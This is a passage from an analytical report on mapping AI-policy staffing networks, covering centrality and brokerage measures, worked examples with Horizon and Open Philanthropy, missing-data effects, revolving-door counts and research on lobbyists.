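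Collapsing also changes the scores. Shvydun (2025) notes in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* that it shortens the paths between people and lowers the betweenness of anyone inside a tightly tied group. The few people who bridge two groups get disproportionately high scores. A fellow who had been through both Horizon and TechCongress would look like a powerful go-between, even if they had never made an introduction.

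A researcher can limit the damage by drawing a tie only where two people's dates overlap and by giving ties from large groups less weight. If each tie from a group of *m* people has a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), two AAAS alumni share a tie of about 1/4,000 and two members of Horizon's 2025 cohort share one of 1/26. Keeping the two-mode data alongside the collapsed map lets others apply different rules.

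### Three scores and five brokerage roles

**Degree centrality** is the number of ties a node has. Dividing by the largest possible number makes networks of different sizes easier to compare:

degree of *i* = (ties of *i*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of nodes. Degree assumes that only direct contact matters. It suits a question such as how many offices a programme has placed someone in.

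**Betweenness centrality** measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness of *i* = (sum, over all pairs *j* and *k*, of the share of their shortest paths that pass through *i*) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2)

If two nodes have two equally short paths between them, and one passes through *i*, the pair adds a half to *i*'s total. Dividing that total by the number of pairs *i* could stand between gives the score. This score assumes that things travel through the network by the shortest route, that every pair is equally likely to exchange something, and that a node in the middle can delay or change what passes through it. Introductions might roughly fit these assumptions, but grants mostly don't, because a think tank usually spends its grant on its own work. Shvydun also tested current-flow betweenness, a variant that counts longer routes as well.

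**Eigenvector centrality** gives a node more credit for ties to nodes that themselves score highly:

score of *i* = (1/λ) × (sum of the scores of all nodes tied to *i*)

The scores depend on one another, so a computer has to solve for them all together. They form the principal eigenvector of the table of ties, and λ is its largest eigenvalue. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the examples below set the highest score to 1. The method assumes that something such as reputation spreads along every tie at once and can flow back again. That is reasonable for standing among experts, but less so for salaries.

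These three scores ignore direction in their basic form. The sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez proposed a count in 1989 that uses it. A node brokers between two others if there is a tie from the source to the broker and another from the broker to the recipient, but none directly from the source to the recipient. The broker's role depends on which groups the three belong to:

- **Coordinator.** All three belong to one group, as when a Senate office passes another office's draft to a third.
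- **Gatekeeper.** The source is an outsider, and the broker and recipient share a group. A committee that forwards a think tank's draft to a senator's office is a gatekeeper.
- **Representative.** The source and broker share a group, and the recipient is outside it, as when one think tank presents another's proposal to a committee.
- **Consultant.** The source and recipient share a group to which the broker doesn't belong. A fellowship programme that carried news from one Senate office to another would be a consultant.
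- **Liaison.** All three belong to different groups, as when a funder pays a fellowship programme that places someone with a senator.

The count assumes that things flow one way and that a broker matters only where the other two have no direct tie. It also includes only two-step paths, so it misses longer chains.

### Nine organisations and ten ties

The example uses nine nodes from Bordelon's October 2023 article: Open Philanthropy, Horizon, RAND, CSET, CNAS, and the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal. Open Philanthropy has ties to Horizon and the three think tanks, which it funded. Horizon has ties to RAND, CSET and the four offices, where it placed fellows. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out committees and agencies and treats each of the ten ties as equal and two-way.

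Horizon has seven ties out of a possible eight, for a degree score of 0.88. Open Philanthropy has four, for a score of 0.50.

For betweenness, each node has eight others around it, which form 28 pairs. Horizon's total comes from three groups of pairs:

- The four Senate offices form six pairs with one another. Horizon is their only tie, so all six paths run through it. This adds 6.
- Each office also forms a pair with Open Philanthropy, RAND, CSET and CNAS. All 16 paths run through Horizon, which adds 16.
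- RAND and CSET have two equally short paths between them, one through Horizon and one through Open Philanthropy. This adds 0.5.

The other five pairs either have a direct tie or connect through Open Philanthropy, so they add nothing to Horizon's total of 22.5. Dividing that by 28 gives a score of 0.80. Open Philanthropy gets 7 from CNAS, which can reach the seven other nodes only through its funder, and 0.5 from the RAND and CSET pair. Its score is 7.5/28, or 0.27. Every other node scores zero.

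On eigenvector centrality, Horizon scores 1.00, Open Philanthropy 0.75, RAND and CSET 0.56 each, the four Senate offices 0.32 each, and CNAS 0.24. Only the Senate offices include people who can vote on a bill, yet each scores little more than half as much as RAND. RAND scores higher because it is tied to both of the best-connected nodes, Horizon and Open Philanthropy.

Horizon's betweenness of 0.80 may overstate its dominance, because the measure counts paths whether or not anything moved along them. Bordelon described money going from Open Philanthropy through Horizon to pay staff in four offices, but those paths account for only 4 of Horizon's 22.5 pairs. Another 12 link think tanks to Senate offices, and 6 link the offices to each other. Nothing suggests that Heinrich's office needed Horizon to reach Rounds's, since the two senators were already working with each other and with Young on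 AI legislation. Adding the three ties among their offices takes three pairs away from Horizon and lowers its score to 0.70.

Weighting the ties by money reverses the order and puts Open Philanthropy ahead of Horizon. Open Philanthropy's reported grants to Horizon, RAND and CSET come to about $115 million over several years. At Horizon's 2023 base salary of $105,000, the four Senate placements would have cost about $420,000 a year. The centrality formulas don't determine which weighting is right, so the analyst has to judge whether money or a placement in a Senate office matters more.

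### Recoding the example

Critics of Horizon often treat it as a part of Open Philanthropy. Bordelon's December 2023 article, for example, called the fellows already in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices "Open Philanthropy fellows". To code the network this way, the researcher merges the Horizon and Open Philanthropy nodes. The tie between them disappears, and their two ties to RAND become one, as do their two ties to CSET. That leaves eight nodes and seven ties, all of them to the merged node. The other seven nodes form 21 pairs, and every path between them runs through the merged node, so it scores 21/21, or 1.00, the highest possible score.

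Merging may be fair for the first class of fellows and less so for later ones. But it raises the funder's centrality score from 0.27 to the maximum without adding any facts about the offices.

The other recoding keeps Horizon separate and adds the AAAS cohort of AI fellows. The new nodes are AAAS, a single node for the five companies that helped pay for the cohort, and four more hosts: the offices of Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly, and the Banking Committee. AAAS has ties to each of the other new nodes, to Heinrich and Rounds, and to Horizon, one of its donors. The network now has 15 nodes and 18 ties, and for each node there are 91 pairs of other nodes.

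Sorting the nodes into sides makes the arithmetic easier. Six nodes can reach the AAAS side only through Horizon: Open Philanthropy, RAND, CSET, CNAS, Young and Blumenthal. The AAAS side also has six nodes: AAAS, the companies, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly and the Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds have ties to both programmes.

- **Horizon.** All 36 paths between the two sides run through it, as do the 12 paths from its own side to Heinrich and Rounds. Paths within its own side add 9.5, and it gets half of the pair formed by Heinrich and Rounds. The total is 58, and 58/91 is 0.64.
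- **AAAS.** Five nodes have no tie except to AAAS. They form 10 pairs with one another and 45 with the other nine nodes. With the other half of the Heinrich and Rounds pair, the total is 55.5, for a score of 0.61.
- **Open Philanthropy.** CNAS still needs it to reach the other 13 nodes, and it keeps half of the pair of RAND and CSET. The total is 13.5, for a score of 0.15.

Open Philanthropy's score has almost halved, though none of its own ties has changed. AAAS is now nearly level with Horizon. The example treats the five companies as one node, but a careful researcher might well list them separately. That smaller decision would put AAAS ahead, with a score of 0.77 to Horizon's 0.54.

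The table compares the codings. Its brokerage column counts directed paths as Gould and Fernandez define them. Ties point from funder to recipient and from programme to host.

| Coding | Node | Ties | Betweenness | Eigenvector, top node = 1 | Brokered paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine nodes | Horizon | 7 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Nine nodes | Open Philanthropy | 4 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Horizon merged into Open Philanthropy | Merged node | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
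| AAAS added, companies as one node | Horizon | 8 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 5 |
| AAAS added, companies as one node | AAAS | 8 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 10 |
| AAAS added, companies as one node | Open Philanthropy | 4 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0 |
| AAAS added, five separate companies | AAAS | 12 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 34 |
| AAAS added, five separate companies | Horizon | 8 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 5 |
| AAAS added, five separate companies | Open Philanthropy | 4 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0 |

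The merged node has the highest possible betweenness score because it lies between every pair of other nodes when the direction of ties is ignored. It has no brokered paths because the brokerage count takes direction into account, and no ties on this map lead into the node. Adding Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna as a source of money would give it seven brokered paths, one to each organisation that it funds or supplies with staff.

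In the nine-node version, Horizon brokers between Open Philanthropy and each of four Senate offices. The name for this role depends on the disputed question of whether Horizon belongs in the same group as its funder. If the researcher treats funders, fellowship programmes and Senate offices as three different groups, Horizon is a "liaison". If Horizon and Open Philanthropy are in the same group, it is a "representative". Presumably Zwetsloot would accept "liaison", and David Skaggs, the former congressman who compared Horizon to a front for a lobby, would choose "representative".

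So anyone who publishes a ranking of this network should publish it under each reasonable coding, to show whether the same organization comes first under all of them. Horizon does not come first under every coding in this example.

### What missing ties do to the scores

The list of ten ties is almost certainly incomplete, though the example has so far treated it as complete. Bordelon wrote that Horizon also had fellows at "several other prominent Washington think tanks", without naming them. If one was CNAS, the extra tie would let CNAS reach the Senate offices without going through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's betweenness would then fall from 0.27 to 0.05, while its degree would stay at four.

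Omitting a tie can distort the scores just as much. Horizon's $150,000 grant to AAAS is small enough for a researcher to miss. Without it, the shortest paths between the two programmes run through the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which had fellows from both. Each office's score rises from zero to 0.23, ahead of Open Philanthropy's 0.15. A reader could easily mistake this error for evidence that the two senators were bringing rival networks together.

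Horizon's lead in the nine-node version is more stable. Horizon still ranks first if any one of the ten ties is missing, although Open Philanthropy's score varies between 0.02 and 0.46 depending on the tie. The decision whether to merge nodes therefore affects who ranks first more than a single missing tie does.

Experiments on larger networks gave broadly similar results. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) tested random networks by deleting or adding nodes and ties at random. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and the centrality measures responded in much the same way. The paper suggests that researchers could therefore put confidence intervals around scores, at least for random networks with random errors. Scores were most accurate for dense networks, except when ties were missing,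 in which case they were more accurate for sparse networks.

Shvydun used 113 real networks, most with fewer than 100 nodes, about the size of many policy maps. He removed or added between 1% and 30% of the ties, made 1,000 altered versions of each network for each type of change, and compared the rankings before and after. Unlike Borgatti and his colleagues, he found large differences between measures. Degree was among the most reliable: even with 30% of ties missing, its rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the originals, where 1 means an identical order. Betweenness and closely related measures were the least reliable, because removing one tie can reroute many shortest paths at once. Lucchese, in a thesis at Leiden University, found the same contrast between degree and betweenness after testing 15 kinds of data error on six networks of company boards.

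The type of network may explain much of the disagreement. Wang (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, found that scores tend to be less resistant to error in networks where a few nodes have most of the ties and a node's neighbours are often tied to one another. Maps of AI safety staff usually have both features, with a few funders who have many grantees and groups of fellows who share a programme. Shvydun's warning about betweenness is therefore a better guide here than the reassuring results from random networks, though 44% of his networks describe characters in films.

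Wang also studied the errors of wrongly merging two nodes and wrongly splitting one, which most earlier work had left out. Each side would accuse the other of making one of these errors with Horizon. The experiments covered degree and eigenvector centrality but not betweenness, which the merge above changed so much.

Random deletion is probably too lenient a test. Shvydun stopped at 30%, but POGO found a far larger share of forms missing among one programme's Senate fellows. The gaps were also clustered, since one office filed nothing for years. Kossinets studied clustered gaps in a network of 16,726 physicists and their 22,016 papers, where each missing paper removed all the ties that depended on it.

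The study measured the shape of the whole network, not the scores of individual people. Losing 14% of the papers or 10% of the authors was enough to make the average number of co-authors wrong by a tenth. Missing papers also made the network look more tightly knit than it was, because physicists who had written a paper together stayed tied to one another while many links between such groups disappeared. Missing survey responses had the opposite effect, so correcting only one of the two problems could make an estimate worse.

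Deborah Raji complained to Bordelon that members of Open Philanthropy's network were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore better coordinated than their critics. A map that left out fellowships with other donors, or jobs outside the movement, could make the members look closer to one another than they are, and it wouldn't show whether they agreed.

A sensible check is to recalculate the scores many times with some ties missing. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how reliable a centrality measure is in a particular network, given assumptions about the errors. For AI safety staff, those assumptions should include losing scattered rows and losing every row from one programme or Senate office at a time. If dropping a single source changes Horizon's rank, the researcher should name that source.

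### A recent map that sizes nodes by connections

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) map about 60 people in leading roles and 40 organisations behind large language models. A tie can be a job, a research collaboration or an investment, and each node's size reflects its number of ties. OpenAI is at the centre, which Fletcher and Khan take to mean that more people have moved to or from it than to or from any other organisation on the map.

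The size of OpenAI's node is a degree score, so it shows only that OpenAI has the most recorded ties among the people and organisations chosen for the map. Shvydun's results suggest that a few missing jobs probably wouldn't change this. The choice of people could matter more, because OpenAI is famous and many of its former staff have founded companies, which makes their careers easy to find.

Node size alone doesn't distinguish a company that attracts researchers from one that loses them. The ties on this map have directions, so arrivals and departures can be counted separately, and the text describes both. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came to OpenAI from Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. Amodei and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic. OpenAI would have a large node on both a map of arrivals and a map of departures, but the two maps would give very different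 impressions of how attractive the company was to work for.

People who return to a former employer raise a coding problem. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and all three went back in January 2026. They give OpenAI six ties if each period of employment counts as one, but only three if each pair of person and employer does. Adding investments to the same total creates another problem, because a node's total could rise when it raises money, even if nobody changes jobs.

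It also makes little sense to compare the node sizes of people and organisations. A researcher may have five employers in a career, while a company can employ thousands of people, so Murati's node will always be smaller than a large company's, however much she shaped the technology.

Fletcher and Khan also write that the intellectual lineage of nearly every important model runs through OpenAI. Degree can't support this claim because it counts only direct ties. To test it, researchers would need to trace paths in date order from a person's work at OpenAI to a later model elsewhere, and find some evidence that the person brought ideas along. The French company Mistral is a partial exception in their own account, since its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. The report lists a data file of the ties among its appendices, which other researchers could use to separate jobs from investments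 and check whether OpenAI remains central.

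## Counting moves between government, think tanks, funders and AI companies

A staff map usually treats a scientist who joins a Senate office and an aide who leaves one for OpenAI as the same kind of tie. People expect very different effects from these moves, so a researcher should count three flows separately:

- **Entry.** Someone moves into government from a think tank, fellowship programme or other body that a funder supports. Critics expect such people to bring the funder's beliefs with them.
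- **Retention.** A fellow takes a permanent government job. Supporters expect this to build up technical skill that the government would otherwise lack.
- **Exit.** An official or staffer leaves for a company or advocacy group. The new employer may be rewarding past decisions or paying for contacts. A reward would leave traces in decisions before the move, and contacts would show up in meetings after it.

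### Jason Matheny's career in date order

Matheny, the head of RAND, has moved both into and out of government.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| To 2018 | Director of IARPA, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies |
| 2019 to March 2021 | Founding director of CSET |
| March 2021 to June 2022 | White House posts on technology and national security |
| Since July 5, 2022 | President and chief executive of RAND |
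| September to December 2023 | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, while running RAND |

His official biography, *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), lists his main jobs in order, but the dates come from several sources. CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021) recorded his move to the White House on March 9, 2021. The Washington Examiner dates his departure to June 2022, and RAND (2022) announced his appointment on June 7.

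Matheny became an Anthropic trustee about 15 months after he left the White House, so he wasn't setting federal technology policy while helping to oversee an AI company. But he was both a trustee and RAND's chief executive in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had worked on. He left the trust that December to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

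His departure is easy to miss. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him among the initial trustees and doesn't mention that he left. The Information, a technology news site, still listed him as a trustee in an organisation chart dated November 12, 2025, and had not removed him by May 18, 2026. The chart therefore still showed a tie that had lasted about three months and ended 29 months earlier. The November version also left out Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, who had become a trustee that June. A map based on that version would include Anthropic's former tie to RAND and miss its current tie to CNAS.

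The direction of each move also matters. Paul Christiano left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in March 2025. A map without arrows would show both moves as the same kind of tie between Anthropic and the institute. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* described Kelly only as a former White House economic adviser, so a researcher who relied on it would miss her tie to the institute.

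Job dates can't show where an official's beliefs came from. Before Matheny joined the White House, he had also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. An article on CSET's website noted that he would help oversee changes the commission had recommended that month. If he pressed for those changes, a critic could attribute that to Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, but he might have been influenced by the commission, a government body. He might also have held the same views since his time at IARPA.

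### Over 100 Biden officials at AI companies

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists over 100 former senior officials who have joined the AI industry. The project, a progressive watchdog group, hopes to keep these people out of senior posts in the next Democratic administration.

Its researchers ran targeted searches for former executive branch employees who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by titles and duties, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records. To qualify, a firm had to depend significantly on AI and not merely use it. That included:

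- hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centres
- developers of AI products such as chatbots
- defence-focused AI developers
- makers of AI hardware
- industry and lobbying groups
- consulting firms that focus on AI, including those with clients in the AI industry
- AI start-ups
- investment firms that prominently back such start-ups
- holding companies with a prominent AI focus

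Someone at a venture capital firm can therefore count the same as a lobbyist for OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) breaks down part of the total, with 22 officials hired by OpenAI, 14 by Anthropic, nine by Meta and three by Palantir (although the text on Palantir mentions only two). These add up to 48, so more than half of the officials went elsewhere.

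They also do very different work. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, a job in which contacts would be useful. Steven Schram, formerly of the State Department, manages Meta's Child Safety Project. A researcher who wants to test whether companies hire officials for their contacts should separate those whose new jobs involve dealing with the government from those whose jobs don't. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes another reason to hire officials, to protect a company's own secrets.

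The tracker's main weakness is that it has no denominator. The researchers looked for officials who had joined AI companies but did not publish how many comparable officials had gone elsewhere. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts. If all 100 people had held those posts, one person per post, they would make up 2.5% of the total. The true share could be lower, because many posts had more than one holder over four years, or higher, because the searches probably missed people. A count of 100 doesn't show that AI companies attract an unusual number of officials.

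### Anthropic's hires and David Sacks's criticism

Anthropic's hires drew the most political attention, although OpenAI had hired more Biden officials. Besides Kelly, Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Benjamin Merkel, a former White House liaison to the Senate. Benjamin Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to the company.

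In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hold back start-ups. On March 1, 2026, he said that Anthropic now employed the Biden officials behind an agenda that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had described, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Andreessen had said that the officials planned to restrict AI to a few large companies and that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Later that month, the site reported, Sacks said that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but that its preferred rules would still protect big companies from new competitors.

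Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the October attack in a public statement, which The Decoder summarised as saying that Anthropic hires people from both parties for their expertise and integrity. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman's venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, so his support isn't independent evidence.

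Sacks could be right that the company and its new staff agree on regulation. People often take jobs with employers whose views they share, which is homophily and needs no bargain. To show that the jobs were rewards, he would need a decision that favoured Anthropic and some sign that the official expected to benefit. The ban on start-ups that Andreessen described never took effect, so it can't be that decision. (Buchanan's part in export controls, which Anthropic supported, is a better candidate.)

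Contacts are an even weaker explanation, at least in the short run. Biden's former staff had few friends in the Trump administration, and hiring them annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Anthropic may have wanted their knowledge, or contacts in a future Democratic administration. It could look outside its own staff for Republican contacts. The Revolving Door Project found that Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million in the first half of 2026, and that one of them, Ballard Partners, had links to Trump. A map of job moves would not include this access.

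### Moves into and out of the Trump administration

The Trump administration has also hired officials from the AI industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) reports both moves but omits Kratsios's more relevant job at Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models.

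This second tracker isn't comparable with the first because it profiles influential people, some of whom, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, never joined the administration. Its one figure with a denominator covers the president's science and technology advisory council, where 12 of the 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Most of them didn't have to leave a company to join, because the council is a part-time advisory body. Coding them as having moved from industry to government would be wrong when they hold both positions at once.

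People are also leaving the Trump administration for AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped write its AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). AI companies have also recruited officials from Trump's first term. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, to its board in February 2026. Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, partly because she gets on with Trump's technology advisers, according to Fortune (2026). Her case fits the explanation that companies hire officials for their contacts much better than the Biden hires do.

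Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the advisory council. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) identified Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing his and Krishnan's work inside the White House. A map that ended Sacks's government ties in March would understate his remaining access.

### How many fellows stay

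Published retention figures for Horizon and TechCongress range from 15% to 100%:

| Claim | What counts as staying | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge on Horizon | "Policy and public service roles" | Fellows who had finished | 100% |
| Horizon | Full-time roles in policy and government | Alumni | Over 90% |
| TechCongress, job advertisement | The public sector | Fellows | Over two-thirds |
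| TechCongress, broader estimate | Government | Fellows | About a third |
| TechCongress, end of 2025 | Full-time congressional staff | 130 fellows | 27% |
| FedScoop on TechCongress | Permanent staff in an office | 13 fellows | 15% |

TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but its own estimate puts only a third in government. The figures are consistent if "public sector" includes the third who go to think tanks and civil society groups. Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge how Horizon's fellowship affects careers, and didn't say how many fellows had finished.

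The earliest retention rate for TechCongress depends on whether fellows who were still serving are counted. FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* reported that the programme had hosted 13 fellows in three years and that two of them, or 15%, had become permanent staff. Six of the 13 belonged to the class of 2018, according to an evaluation by TechCongress. If those six were still serving, only seven fellows had finished, and the rate was two in seven, or 29%. That is close to the 27% for the end of 2025, so retention in Congress may have changed little as the programme grew.

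The rate can be low even if fellows want to stay. All the Horizon fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed planned to stay in public service, but an office can hire only if it has the money and, in the House, an opening under the limit of 18 permanent staff. A survey should therefore ask fellows separately whether they wanted a government job, were offered one and accepted it, so that a shortage of jobs isn't mistaken for a lack of commitment.

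### What research on lobbyists shows

The best causal evidence on the revolving door comes from lobbyists, whose revenue is public. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, examines former congressional staff who became lobbyists. It measures how their revenue changed when a senator they had worked for left office, using lobbyists who lost no such contact to estimate what would otherwise have happened.

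The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24% as soon as the senator left, and it stayed down. The drop was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy the day after the senator left as the day before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection. This is strong evidence that clients value access, but it doesn't show that the access changed any law, because clients can pay for access that has no effect.

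*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, compared contacts with expertise more directly. It used lobbyists' campaign donations to identify their political contacts. When those politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists tended to follow them to new subjects, such as from health to defence. This suggests that the relationship mattered more than knowledge of the subject. But politicians also listened to some specialists from the opposite party. Contacts brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did.

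Connections to staff can be valuable too. Joshua McCrain's *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018) matched the job histories of congressional staff with lobbying records. New lobbyists whose connections to staff were one standard deviation higher brought in about 18% more revenue in their first year. Better-connected people may also be more talented, so this is weaker causal evidence than the 24% fall.

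Michael Shepherd and Hye Young You found in *Exit Strategy* (2020) that members of Congress legislated more productively when they employed staff who later became lobbyists, especially in those employees' last term. The members sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients most often pay for, and gave lobbying firms more access in the employees' final years. Staff may have been advertising their skills to future employers. But these are associations, and ambitious members might simply attract staff whom lobbying firms want.

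Most of these findings apply only partly to nonprofit fellows, who don't sell lobbying. The 24% figure has no equivalent for a former fellow at a think tank, since no client pays for their calls to Congress. A researcher could still use the same method to check whether former fellows have fewer meetings with congressional staff, or fewer invitations to testify, after the member who hosted them leaves office. McCrain's finding probably applies better, because fellows mostly work with other staff and many of their classmates stay in Washington. When fellows first arrive, they most resemble the specialists in Bertrand and her colleagues' study, since offices take fellows for what they know.

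Shepherd and You's argument about career concerns may apply even more strongly to fellows, because they have to find another job within about a year. A fellow who hopes to work for a think tank funded by Coefficient Giving has a reason to choose topics the funder cares about, even if nobody asks them to, but one who hopes for a permanent job in the same office has a reason to please the member instead. None of the four studies tests whether people bring a funder's beliefs into government, which was the main accusation against Horizon.

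### Limits on lobbying after government service

Federal law restricts whom former officials may contact, but doesn't generally stop them from taking a job with an AI company. The main provision, section 207 of the criminal code, permanently bars former executive branch employees from representing someone else before the government on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or grant, if they worked on it personally and substantially in office. The ban doesn't usually cover general rules, so someone who helped write an export regulation could later lobby on it.

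Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not try to influence their former agency on someone else's behalf. The most senior must wait two years, and may not lobby senior officials in other agencies either. Biden's appointees had signed a stricter pledge, but on his first day back in office Trump revoked the executive order that required it.

Legal limits on lobbying by former congressional staff apply to those who earned at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 when members earn $174,000. Former Senate staff who meet that threshold may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year after they leave. The House rule is looser and mostly covers the former staffer's own office or committee.

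Many people in the AI safety network escape these limits:

- **Most congressional fellows.** They aren't on the congressional payroll, so the pay test doesn't fit them. Horizon's planned base salary of $130,000 would fall just short even if it counted. A Senate fellow who signs Form 41.4 probably comes under a separate Senate rule, which bars a senator's former staff from lobbying that senator's office for a year if they become lobbyists.
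- **People who only give advice.** A former official may usually explain to colleagues whom to call and what to say, as long as someone else makes the call.
- **University staff.** The one-year and two-year bans don't apply to official work for a university. Someone who left the White House for CSET, which belongs to Georgetown, could contact former colleagues at once. Someone who left for Anthropic could not.
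- **Officials who change branch.** The one-year ban for executive branch officials doesn't cover Congress. Chhabra gave a Senate subcommittee written testimony for Anthropic, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), less than a year after the Biden administration ended.

Lobbying registers miss many of the same people. A person has to register only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A former official who runs a company's policy team but rarely calls anyone in government may never appear.

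### Turning counts into rates

For fellows, a good starting measure is:

retention rate = (fellows in a federal job 12 months after finishing) / (all fellows who finished at least 12 months ago)

Follow-up should start when each fellow finishes, because programmes differ in length and have changed over time. For example, the Siegel Family Endowment (2023) described TechCongress fellowships of ten and twelve months, about a month shorter than the current ones. Checking each person's job on one fixed date also prevents a programme from counting a job that someone held for only a few weeks.

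Suppose 20 fellows finish a programme. A year later, nine work for the government, six for think tanks and three in industry, and nobody can find the other two. The retention rate is 9/20, or 45%, if only government jobs count. Including think tanks raises it to 75%, and also leaving out the two missing people raises it to 83%. Because the rate depends on which jobs and people are counted, a programme should publish the full breakdown.

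Even a 45% rate is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because people who apply to work in government may well end up there anyway. The best comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a place. If five of 20 such applicants had federal jobs a year later, their rate would be 25%, and the fellowship would seem to add 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −9 to +49 points. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference would take about 85 fellows, or roughly three of Horizon's recent classes, and as many comparison applicants.

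To count exits, the researcher should start with a list of senior posts on the last full day of the Biden administration and find out where each holder worked 18 months later. Suppose 30 of the 200 officials who had dealt with AI policy joined AI companies, as did 40 of the 800 who had not. The rates are 15% and 5%, so officials who had dealt with AI policy were three times as likely to join. Comparing only the number of hires would hide this difference, because most of the people hired had not dealt with AI policy.

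A gap like that still wouldn't prove that companies reward favourable decisions, because officials who know about AI are useful to AI companies whatever they decided. To test for rewards, the researcher would have to compare, within the 200, officials whose decisions had helped a particular company with those whose decisions had hurt it. If the company hired both at the same rate, it was probably paying for their knowledge or contacts.

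## Testing whether a central position means influence or only access

Horizon had the highest betweenness score in the nine-node example. Even if it still came first when the calculation was repeated with perfect records, that would show only that Horizon was well placed, not whether Senator Heinrich's office had written anything it wouldn't have written without a fellow.

A centrality score measures influence if a higher score goes with larger changes in decisions, compared with what would have happened without the ties. If it goes only with more meetings, hearings and returned calls, it measures access. Nobody can observe what an office would have done without its fellow. A researcher can observe only a gap between offices, which has two parts:

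gap between host offices and others = effect of the fellows + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 40% of offices that host a fellow sponsor an AI safety bill, compared with 10% of other offices. If 35% of the host offices would have sponsored one without a fellow, the fellows account for 5 points of the 30-point gap, and the hosts' existing interest in AI accounts for the other 25.

The betweenness score also has to predict influence better than a simple count of fellows. Horizon's score reflects its ties to RAND and CSET as well as its Senate placements. If those ties add influence, its four Senate fellows should have more effect on policy than four equally able fellows from a programme with no think tank ties. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI policy, though researchers have tested simpler versions of the question in other policy areas.

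### Brokers with a reputation for influence

Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould, who devised the five brokerage roles, also tested whether brokers are influential. In *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994), they used Laumann and Knoke's interviews, in which more than 100 organisations in US health policy said whom they exchanged information with and whom they considered especially influential. Fernandez and Gould counted how often each organisation stood between two others that had no direct contact, and compared that count with its reputation for influence.

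Brokers tended to have stronger reputations, but a government agency that connected outside groups, as a liaison or a consultant, gained influence only if it did not take sides on the policies in dispute. Groups presumably become more careful about what they tell an agency once it has sided with their opponents. The dilemma in the title is that a government body can benefit from its position only while it avoids openly using that position to get the result it wants.

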